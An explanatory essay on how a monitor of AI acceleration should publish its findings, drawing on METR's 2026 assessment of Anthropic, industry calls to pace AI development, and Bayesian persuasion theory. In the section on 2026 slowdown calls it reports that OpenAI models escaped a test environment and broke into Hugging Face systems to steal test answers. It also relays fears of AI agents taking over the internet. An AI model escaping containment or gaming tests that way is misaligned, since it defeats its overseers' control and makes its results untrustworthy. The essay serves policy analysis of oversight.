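# How a monitor should publish its assessments of AI acceleration

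## What a monitor of AI acceleration announces, and who must respond

AI acceleration is an increase in the rate of AI progress, especially one caused by AI systems doing AI research. The leading AI companies now use their own models to write code, run experiments and sometimes propose the next experiment, so each generation of models helps build the one after it. The end point of this trend would be recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without people. No company says it has reached that point. Some economic models predict that automating AI research could produce many years' worth of progress at the current rate in months, according to *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models.

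A monitor of AI acceleration is a government body or independent organisation that assesses how fast AI is progressing and announces what it finds. It can choose how much to announce and when. If it estimates a 35% chance that acceleration has become dangerous, it could publish that number, publish only the word "elevated", or publish nothing until the spring. Information design, a branch of game theory, studies how such choices change what other people do. For AI, the most important audience is the developers and governments that could slow the work down, hardly any of which are willing to do so alone.

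### Measuring acceleration

The acceleration factor is the current rate of progress on a stated measure divided by the rate in a stated earlier period. With a factor of 2, one year brings as much progress as two years did in the earlier period.

The choice of period can change an estimate of acceleration a good deal. *Over eight months of progress in two* shows this with ECI, an index that Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses to track model capability. If the earlier period ends with the release of Claude Opus 4.5, growth rises from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, a factor of 1.86. If it ends with Opus 4.6, growth rises from 15.7 points a year to 67.4, a factor of 4.28. The larger figure depends on about two months of data and, in effect, on one unusually strong model, Claude Mythos Preview.

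The choice of measure also matters. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reported that the company's typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and warned that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 of Anthropic's research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much as they would have without AI. Thomas Kwa of METR started from the eightfold figure and, under standard economic assumptions, estimated that productivity had increased by a factor of more than two. All three numbers describe how much more a person produces, not how much faster AI progresses, which also depends on computing power and on the work people still do by hand. Anthropic found, for example, that human review of code had become a new bottleneck.

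Indices of model capability also disagree. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd compared Anthropic's index with one from the research group Epoch AI and could not get a clear explanation of the difference. His best guess was that Anthropic's index includes more coding and more tasks that a model does on its own, while mathematics drives the upper end of Epoch's.

### Who makes the assessments

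AI companies hold most of the evidence. After an expert workshop in July 2025, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) concluded in *When AI Builds AI* (January 2026) that almost all information about automated AI research came from patchy, voluntary releases by companies.

Independent evaluators have moved closer since then. METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report (*Progress Report*, 2026). In November it published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), probably the nearest thing so far to a monitor's announcement about acceleration itself. AP (2026) reduced the assessment to one finding, that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. Many readers will see only the headline, however long the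 monitor's own report is.

Governments have their own testing bodies, among them the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the United States. In the summer of 2026, US officials acted on their own judgement and made OpenAI delay the full release of its GPT-5.6 model after finding capabilities similar to those that had led them to restrict two Anthropic models, as Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). The officials were judging what a particular model could do rather than how fast the field was moving.

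Expert panels are the remaining source. The best known is the group behind the International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs. Panels can pool a lot of knowledge, but they agree on little about acceleration. For example, the experts at CSET's workshop disagreed on whether AI progress was more likely to speed up or level off.

### The calls of 2026 to slow together

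On 4 June 2026 Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, and that it expected to do so itself if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It thought a pause by one company would achieve much less, since it would mainly change who was in front. It also wrote that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. A monitor's announcement is an obvious candidate for the trigger.

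In early July the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, recommended that the United States and China agree to a "verified slowdown". The plan, described in Axios' *First look* (2026), would spread development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test. A week later more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a petition titled "Pacing the Frontier", which Mowshowitz reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the petition. By one count Mowshowitz quoted,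 the signers made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's.

People who agree that there should be a brake may still disagree about when to use it. Micah Carroll of OpenAI, who signed the petition, wrote that an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development might become urgent in the near future. A colleague who also signed wrote that he did not favour stopping. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* likewise found that the signers did not really agree with one another. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, complained that the wording played down the danger. The petition therefore did not settle how likely harm must be before slowing down is justified.

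Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he called for slower progress now, and gave two reasons. Since roughly the summer, he wrote, AI had been advancing drastically faster, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. The other reason was the Hugging Face incident. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of AI agents, no better behaved, could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. His plan has three steps:

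1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

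Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind quickly posted that they agreed that a slower pace was needed, as Isaac reported in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (2026). In November, Amodei also proposed legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He still called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, and noted that a White House accord had by then backed steps similar to his first.

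Critics doubted the companies' motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the companies' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Economists call the underlying problem cheap talk, meaning messages that are free to send, impossible to check and not binding. A social media post in favour of slowing is close to a pure case, but letting evaluators into the building, as Anthropic has since begun to do, is not.

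### Why the response has to be joint

Axios described the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by racing whatever the others do, even though all would be better off if all slowed. On that view, a developer that was certain its rivals would slow would still race, so a monitor could do little unless it showed a danger so great that racing was no longer in a developer's interest.

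Anthropic's conditional pledge fits another kind of game, in which each party finds an action more attractive the more it expects the others to take it. Economists call such actions strategic complements. A company that would pause if its rivals paused, but sees little point in pausing alone, will decide based on what it expects its rivals to do, and a monitor can change those expectations.

Verification largely determines which of the two games the developers are playing. Anthropic conceded that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that whoever continues while others pause could take the lead. If nobody can detect cheating, the dilemma comes back. The problem is harder between states, and CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* treats the proposal as extremely complex arms control. Applying the theory of complements to AI therefore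 assumes that developers can at least roughly check on one another.

A set of choices is an equilibrium if no party would gain by changing its own choice alone. If two developers would each slow down only if the other did, there are two equilibria, one in which both slow down and one in which both race. Joint slowing, in which all the relevant developers or states slow down together, is therefore possible in such a game but not guaranteed.

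Common knowledge helps to decide between public and private warnings. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A warning that a monitor reads out at a press conference becomes common knowledge between two developers in the room. If the monitor instead sends each developer the warning in a sealed letter, it does not become common knowledge, because neither developer knows what the other received.

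### Beliefs, rules and formats

A prior is the probability someone gives a claim before hearing a message, and a posterior is the probability they give it afterwards. If a developer thinks there is a 29% chance of danger and raises its estimate to 80% after reading the monitor's bulletin, its prior is 29% and its posterior is 80%.

An announcement rule determines which public or private message the monitor sends for each possible assessment. (Economists call this an information structure.) For example, the rule might be to publish "elevated" if the assessment is above 30% and "normal" otherwise. How much a message should change a reader's beliefs depends on the rule. Unless readers know it, they have to guess what "elevated" implies, and they may suspect that the monitor picked the word for effect.

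Commitment is the monitor's ability to bind itself to an announcement rule before it knows what it will find. A statute would provide commitment if it required the monitor to publish every quarter, in a fixed format, whatever the result. METR had limited commitment in its work on Anthropic. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted information.

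Rules differ in many details, but three broad formats cover most of what a monitor might do.

- **Coarse levels** sort assessments into a few named classes. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development runs a tracker that labels events as AI incidents or AI hazards, and in *AI Industry Employees Petition US Government to Slow AI Development* its software filed the July petition as a hazard, on the ground that harm was plausible but had not occurred. Company safety thresholds also belong here.
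- **Continuous estimates** give a number or a range. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported. A published acceleration factor would be another example.
- **Delayed disclosure** holds the message back, whatever its form. Some delay happens without anyone planning it. On 5 November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

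A monitor can combine them, for instance by publishing a level at once and the estimate behind it six months later.

### A running example

Suppose one monitor watches two developers. Acceleration either is dangerous or is not, and after investigating, the monitor will put the probability of danger at 5%, 35% or 80%. Everyone knows beforehand that these results have chances of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The prior is the average of the three, weighted by their chances:

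0.5 × 5% + 0.3 × 35% + 0.2 × 80% = 2.5% + 10.5% + 16% = 29%

Each developer hears the monitor's announcement, updates its beliefs, and decides whether to slow down or race. That decision depends on what the developer expects its rival to do.

| Whose preference | Situation | Prefers slowing from a posterior of |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer | Sure that its rival slows | 50% |
| Each developer | Sure that its rival does not slow | 75% |
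| Society | Choosing between joint slowing and none | 30% |

The thresholds of 50% and 75% differ because of strategic complementarity, which means that a developer has more reason to slow if its rival slows too. At a posterior of 60%, for example, both developers slowing is an equilibrium, and so is both racing. A developer that is unsure what its rival will do has a threshold between 50% and 75%.

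Society's threshold is lower because much of the damage from a disaster would fall on people outside the companies. A developer weighs only its own losses against the revenue and position it would give up by slowing. At an assessment of 35%, society would want both developers to slow, but a developer that learned the exact figure would race even if it were certain that its rival was slowing. Without an announcement, beliefs stay at 29%, one percentage point below society's threshold, and both developers race.

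These numbers are illustrative, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple and to create a conflict of interest in the middle case. Nobody has measured such thresholds for real developers. The example also assumes that both developers start from the same prior and draw the same conclusion from the same message, which may be harder to defend. Participants in CSET's workshop disagreed about how AI research works, and CSET warned that new data might therefore not bring their views closer.

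## METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026

CSET doubted that new data would bring people's views closer together. METR's assessment of Anthropic is an early test of that doubt, because forecasters, journalists and legislators all responded to the assessment within a month.

### Eleven weeks inside the company

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR had the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute (the computing power used to build a model), headcount and use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

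Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. It learned about them from Anthropic's records and from researchers who could explain the numbers. The records included much that outsiders never see. One of the most useful items was the date each model became available to most Anthropic employees. A timeline of product launches can miss part of the trend, because a model may already be helping to build its successor while the public is using the previous generation, and some models never go on sale.

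METR kept sole control of its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could decline individual requests. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion. This loss matters because a shift of compute towards safety would be one of the more visible signs that a developer is changing its behaviour. METR also disclosed that one member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

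### What the numbers measure

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. (A task is well specified if the goal is clear and somebody can grade the result.) METR wrote that it would not be surprised if the speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

| Figure | What it measures | Basis |
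|---|---|---|
| About 2 | Current pace on well-specified tasks, relative to March 2024 to October 2025 | METR's overall judgement, including redacted evidence |
| 1.9 | Growth of Anthropic's capability index since October 2025, relative to the earlier rate | Main statistical analysis, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| 1.1 to 2.9 | The same | Range across alternative choices of analysis |
| 1.4 | The same, with models from all developers included | Statistical analysis |
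| About 80% | Share of the current acceleration due to AI | METR's subjective estimate |
| About 12 | How much faster staff said they worked with the best internal model | Informal polls on Slack, the office chat service |

The capability index is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The 95% interval around 1.9 is too narrow for most purposes because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Based on the index alone, a reader could reasonably believe that Anthropic had hardly accelerated or that it had nearly tripled its pace.

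Earlier estimates depended on about two months of data and one unusually strong model, and the unreleased models helped with this problem. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepted that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview on an otherwise unchanged trend. The unreleased models make that reading much harder to defend. With them, the estimate is 1.9, up from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document, and METR also found a lasting change more plausible than a one-time jump.

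Other evidence suggests a smaller acceleration. Anthropic may have had a slow stretch before late 2025, which would make the later increase look larger than it is. The benchmarks are also close to saturated, meaning the best models already answer most of the questions correctly. To explain the lower figure of 1.4, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. If the earlier scores were too low, 1.9 overstates the change.

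Attributing the acceleration to AI is harder still. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed heavily in late 2025, and that AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher said people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now tried far more of them with AI. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, although researchers reported "signs of life".

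The figures of 2 and 12 look inconsistent, but they measure different things. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, showed how both could be true. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted material. The argument has three steps:

1. A model's capability depends on training compute and on better methods. If compute grows no faster than before, methods have to improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. (If the two had contributed equally, the rate for methods would have to triple.) Cotra used a range of 2 to 3.
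2. Better methods come from researchers' labour and from compute for experiments. If both matter equally and only labour increases, labour has to rise by the square of the improvement, which gives a factor of 4 to 9.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the required factor grows over time. Cotra's rough figure for late 2026 was 10.

The match with 12 is suggestive, but perhaps less so than it looks. Cotra called the estimate very uncertain, and METR treated the Slack polls, in which staff voted with emoji, as very loose evidence. METR had also criticised Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report for relying on a small staff survey, citing its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

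### The line at a factor of two

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's safety rules, took effect on 8 July. According to Cotra, its threshold for dramatic acceleration has two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that automating research caused the acceleration, rather than growth in compute or other inputs.

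On 14 August Anthropic published a Risk Report covering February to July. It rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less confidence than before, partly because its best task-based tests had saturated, as ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) noted. Estimates of how much AI was speeding up research therefore mattered more. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...".

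METR also read the private version, and Brinsa compares the two. Anthropic's private central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used the private figures to make its own calculation and got 1.97 from one of the leading indicators. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

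The gap between 1.97 and 2 is 1.5%, far smaller than the error in any estimate of acceleration. It matters only because 2 is the threshold at which the company reports that it has crossed its own warning line. The public wording was also compatible with a factor of 1.2, so a reader who had only that wording could not tell whether Anthropic was far from the threshold or had practically reached it.

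Reporting only that the estimate is below 2 also leaves out how likely the true factor is to be above 2. Suppose we treat METR's later interval for the index as a probability distribution, with half the probability above 1.9 and an upper tail that follows a normal curve on a logarithmic scale. The chance that the true factor exceeds 2 is then about 40%. "Less than two" would be the more likely answer, but a developer deciding whether to slow down would want to know about the 40%.

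Another difficulty is that people used "a factor of two" for different comparisons. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) paraphrased the August report as comparing research with AI to the same research without it. METR's headline figure compares the present pace of progress with the past pace, whatever the cause. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI has raised the pace by a factor of 1.8, or about 1.7 if the share applies on a logarithmic scale. METR's finding could therefore be correct even if AI contributed less than a factor of two. The policy uses a third comparison, with the fastest sustained rate in the past, which may be higher than METR's average for March 2024 to October 2025.

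In its review of the August report, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already passed the early warning threshold. These judgements are compatible because an early warning should come before the danger. But METR published the review on 5 November, almost twelve weeks after the report it corrected.

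In the same week as METR's publications, Anthropic amended its share prospectus to say that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra argued on 6 November that it had already done so. In the document accompanying Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic said it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reported that a second amendment, a day later, said Anthropic had determined that it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, not on what it had observed from current models.

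These statements can all be true, because the policy covers progress that Anthropic expects as well as progress it observes. The timing does not show whether METR prompted the determination, because Anthropic already had all the data and had told investors that the threshold was close.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk, but METR could still publish the conclusions. Its table of what it saw but could not describe includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. A reader would most want this information to judge whether the acceleration will continue.

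Anthropic said it made the redactions because the information could help other developers accelerate. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and added that the details were commercially sensitive. METR reported this reasoning without endorsing it. It complained that the public had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal", and noted that criticising redactions might affect its future access to companies.

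The reason for the redactions has some merit. If a full account of how Anthropic sped up its research allowed a competitor to do the same, publishing it would worsen the problem that the monitor exists to report. But a company that only wanted to protect its lead would give the same reason, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the material was redacted for each purpose.

Publishing everything would probably not have ended the argument. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain about it. But readers could at least have formed their own view. Instead, they have a public case built largely on AECI, plus an assurance that METR's judgement also draws on evidence they cannot see. Mowshowitz took this to imply that the full case was stronger than the published one. A reader who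 trusts METR less could reasonably give the redacted evidence little weight.

### Revised forecasts

Coverage of METR's result left out much of its uncertainty. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, the Associated Press report by Chan and Huamani (2026), compared Anthropic's pace with "a year earlier", whereas METR had used an average over about nineteen months. Mowshowitz called the range of 1.3 to 3 a confidence interval, but METR had offered it informally as a range of values that would not surprise it. The press also had an obvious angle, because the company whose chief executive had called for slower progress in September was speeding up and was about to sell shares to the public.

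Specialists took the number seriously, some because they had expected a much lower one. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, had predicted an acceleration of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Cotra called the assessment the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years.

The largest documented revision came from the AI Futures Project, whose scenario *AI 2027* had been among the better-known forecasts of rapid automation. By the group's definition, a "superhuman AI researcher" exists roughly when a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its automated ones. In August its most bullish member, Daniel Kokotajlo, had put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50%. On 10 November Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now thought it likely to happen in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They calculated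 from METR's figures that the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collected other reactions a week later. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thought AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030. These revisions followed METR's report, but Christiano and Patel have many sources of information, so it is hard to say how much the report influenced each of them.

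Mowshowitz himself made only minor changes. He thought the companies had been saying much the same thing for months, and Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 about six weeks earlier. If he is right, METR contributed partly by adding credibility, because some readers who had discounted the claim when it came from a company accepted it from an outsider with access. METR also provided new data, particularly on the internal models, and it is difficult to separate the effect of the data from the effect of METR's credibility.

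Mowshowitz acknowledged that there were also many sceptics, and the public evidence gives them a fair amount of support. A reader who puts most weight on the figure of 1.4, the saturated benchmarks or the gap between well-specified tasks and open-ended work can remain unconvinced of a doubling after reading the assessment. Several forecasters moved a long way in the same direction, but the data did not produce agreement, so CSET's doubt about new data was at least partly right.

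### Little sign of slowing

Beliefs changed much more than conduct did. By 4 December, no developer had publicly attributed a slowdown to METR's findings, and no government had announced a slowdown. Anthropic formally determined that it had met its threshold, which changed what the company said about itself. It also changed its conduct by agreeing to host outside evaluators, but it had done so in September.

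Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read Anthropic's October prospectus as already ruling out pacing by one company alone. He also took the company's core business plan to be recursive self-improvement, without which it expected to lose to its rivals. An announcement that Anthropic is accelerating does little to change such a plan. Anthropic had supplied the data, so it presumably learned less from the result than anyone else, and the result gave it no reason to expect its competitors to slow down. News that a rival has doubled its pace could even give those competitors a reason to hurry.

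One month is a short time, and a slowdown might not be visible from outside, especially without the check on compute that Anthropic dropped.

The policy response so far has been to seek the missing evidence. The journalist Kelsey Piper proposed that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Mowshowitz agreed and said legislators should ask for everything else the company knows and thinks about acceleration.

The UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee asked Anthropic for the unredacted report on 27 November. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December. White broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, called the findings serious and accepted that the redactions made them hard to verify. White also pointed to Amodei's proposals for legislation and to voluntary steps towards them, but did not say that Anthropic had slowed its research. The committee's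 chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that commercial sensitivity was a reason not to publish the material, but that Anthropic could still show it to a parliamentary committee in confidence. He asked for a copy by 11 December.

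## How the choice of signal changes what a developer does

METR's estimate moved many forecasters, but no developer publicly slowed down because of it in the following month. Beliefs can change a lot without affecting a decision. A developer that slows down only when it thinks danger is at least 50% likely will keep racing if its estimate rises from 29% to 45%, but will slow down if it rises from 49% to 51%. A monitor that wants to affect what developers do therefore has to consider which beliefs its messages will produce and how often those beliefs will reach the threshold.

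### The prosecutor and the judge

Economists call this problem Bayesian persuasion. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) introduced it with the example of a prosecutor who wants a conviction in every case. The prosecutor and the judge both start from a 30% probability that the defendant is guilty, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate (which tests to order, whom to subpoena) but must report the full result.

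If the investigation always uncovers the truth, the judge convicts 30% of the time. The prosecutor wins more convictions with a less accurate investigation. Out of 100 defendants, it points to guilt for all 30 who are guilty and for 30 of the 70 who are innocent. When it points to guilt, the judge puts the probability of guilt at 50% and convicts, so the conviction rate is 60%. The judge knows throughout that the prosecutor designed the investigation to win convictions.

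With a monitor in the prosecutor's place and a developer in the judge's, the order of events is:

1. The monitor commits itself publicly to an announcement rule.
2. It investigates, reaches an assessment and sends the message that the rule prescribes.
3. The developer, who knows the rule, uses Bayes' theorem to work out its posterior.
4. The developer slows down or races.

Whatever the rule, the developer's possible posteriors must average to its prior:

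Σ Pr(message) × posterior after that message = prior

For the judge, this is 0.4 × 0% + 0.6 × 50% = 30%. A message can raise the developer's estimate only if other messages would have lowered it, so a monitor that announced "danger" every quarter regardless of the evidence would not change the estimate. Kamenica and Gentzkow proved that Bayes' theorem imposes no other restriction. If the sender can learn the truth, some rule will produce any set of posteriors that averages to the prior.

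The theory assumes that the sender can commit to a signal. Kamenica and Gentzkow thought this reasonable where the law compels disclosure, or where researchers must register a clinical trial before enrolling patients. Without commitment, a sender can achieve at most the same result and may achieve less.

### One developer that is sure its rival slows

In the running example, the monitor's assessment is 5%, 35% or 80%, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A developer that is sure its rival slows needs a posterior of at least 50% before it slows too. If the monitor publishes its percentage, this developer slows only when that percentage is 80%, which happens 20% of the time.

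Suppose the monitor instead publishes "normal" at 5% and "alert" at either 35% or 80%. A developer that hears "alert" calculates:

(0.3 × 35% + 0.2 × 80%) / (0.3 + 0.2) = 26.5% / 0.5 = 53%

The developer now slows down 50% of the time, in exactly the cases where society wants it to. Adding a third level by splitting "alert" into "elevated" for 35% and "severe" for 80% would undo this gain, because a developer that heard "elevated" would know the figure was 35% and would race.

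With two possible states and two actions, each side's expected benefit from slowing rises linearly with the probability of danger and is zero at that side's threshold. The table therefore gives society's gain in percentage points above 30% and the developer's in points above 50%, averaged over all the monitor's possible results. The two scales may not be comparable.

| Announcement rule | How often the developer slows | Society's gain | Developer's gain |
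|---|---|---|---|
| No announcement | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Exact percentage, or three levels | 20% | 10.0 | 6.0 |
| Two levels, "alert" at 35% and 80% | 50% | 11.5 | 1.5 |
| Two levels, "alert" as often as possible | 53.3% | 10.7 | 0 |

The developer slows down two and a half times as often under the two-level alert, but society's gain rises by only 15%. This is because all the extra slowing happens at 35%, where society only just prefers it.

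The last row comes from a geometric method that works for any such problem. Let v(μ) be the monitor's expected payoff when the developer's posterior is μ. A rule with two messages produces two posteriors, and its average payoff is the height, at the prior, of the straight line joining the points on the graph of v at those posteriors. The concave envelope V(μ) is the largest z for which (μ, z) lies in the convex hull of the graph, the smallest convex shape that contains it. This is the greatest height that such lines can reach at μ, so with a prior of μ₀ the best rule is worth V(μ₀). The monitor gains from persuasion only if V(μ₀) is greater than v(μ₀).

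For a monitor that cares only about how often the developer slows, v is 0 below 50% and 1 at or above it. The envelope rises from 0 at μ = 0 to 1 at μ = 50%, and its height at the prior of 29% is 58%. This monitor cannot reach 58% because it never becomes certain that there is no danger. The lowest belief it can produce is 5%, and a line from 0 at that belief to 1 at μ = 50% has a height of (29 − 5) / (50 − 5) = 53.3% at the prior. To reach 53.3%, the monitor would also have to announce "alert" after one in fifteen of its 5% results, which would lower the posterior after an alert to exactly 50% and leave society worse off.

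### When the monitor should publish everything

Vagueness helps in this example because the developer and society disagree about what to do at 35%. If the developer had to pay for all the damage it might cause, its threshold would presumably fall to society's 30%. It would then slow at both 35% and 80% if given the exact figures, so the monitor would gain nothing by being vague. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that, in general, full disclosure is best whenever v is convex, meaning that its graph never bends downwards. When the monitor and a single decision-maker share the same aims, v is always convex, because the decision-maker uses any further information just as the monitor would. This result does not carry over to several developers who each wait for the others.

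Better evidence also weakens the case for publishing vague assessments. If the monitor could know for certain whether acceleration was dangerous, the developer would slow down if it was and race otherwise, as society wants. The developer and society disagree only when the probability of danger is intermediate.

Someone trying to influence a decision can do best by disclosing everything, even when their aims differ from the decision-maker's. In another of Kamenica and Gentzkow's examples, a lobbyist funds a study to influence a politician, who will choose whatever policy the evidence suggests is best for society. The lobbyist's ideal is a weighted average of the policy that is best for society and a fixed, extreme one. However extreme the fixed policy is, the lobbyist should fund a fully revealing study if the weight on society's best policy is above one half, and no study if it is below.

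Suppose instead that a developer can slow by degrees, and slows by a percentage equal to its posterior. Society always wants it to slow by 20 points more than the monitor's assessment, and society's loss is the square of the shortfall. The average loss is then 20² plus the variance of the assessments that share a message. Using the same message for 35% and 80% increases that variance and leaves the average shortfall at 20 points. The argument for a two-level alert therefore depends on the decision being all-or-nothing, such as whether to trigger a pause, and is much weaker when the developer is deciding how much computing power to move from capabilities to safety.

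### When a simple cutoff is the best rule

A real assessment could be any number from 0% to 100%, and the best rule for publishing it might in principle be very complicated. In *The Simple Economics of Optimal Persuasion*, Dworczak and Martini (2019) show how to check whether a proposed rule is optimal. They model the sender as a consumer who buys posterior beliefs at market prices, with the prior belief as the budget.

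They also found a condition under which the best rule is monotone, meaning that each message stands for a single value or an unbroken range of values. *On Monotone Persuasion* (Kolotilin, Li and Zapechelnyuk, 2024) explains that it is enough for the state to be continuous and for the payoff curve to have no stretch that is concave, then convex, then concave again. *Monotone persuasion* (Mensch, 2021) gives a simpler condition for a choice between two actions, such as slowing and racing. A monotone rule is optimal if the sender's benefit from the higher action increases with the state. Slowing meets this condition because society benefits more from it when danger is more likely.

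"Upper censorship" is a monotone rule under which the sender reveals every value below a cutoff and sends a single message for everything above it. Kolotilin, Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2022) showed in *Censorship as optimal persuasion* that this rule is optimal for every prior if and only if the payoff curve is S-shaped, first convex and then concave.

Their result also covers listeners with different thresholds. If the monitor wants as many listeners as possible to slow down, its payoff tracks the share whose threshold is below the posterior. The payoff curve is S-shaped when the thresholds cluster around a single peak. An extension covers a monitor that shares society's aims, as long as every listener's threshold is above society's and the thresholds follow a bell curve or another log-concave distribution (one whose logarithm is concave).

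Such a monitor would publish exact figures when the danger is low and a single word when it is high, which is probably the opposite of what most people would expect. It loses nothing by publishing low figures, because they would not lead a developer to slow down however the monitor worded them. At intermediate figures, an alert is persuasive only if the monitor also issues the same alert at the highest ones.

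When only a few results are possible, the best rule may involve chance, as with the alert after one in fifteen of the 5% results. Kolotilin, Li and Zapechelnyuk note that a bank regulator may be unable to randomise its stress-test scores credibly, and an AI monitor would surely have the same difficulty. If the sender can use only monotone rules without randomisation, the best one has the same cutoff and places the borderline result either entirely inside the top group or entirely outside it.

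They also studied a society split into two camps, where the best unrestricted rule may use one message for both very low and very high values but not for those in between. No public body could defend such a rule. The best monotone rule in such cases is either a single cutoff or silence.

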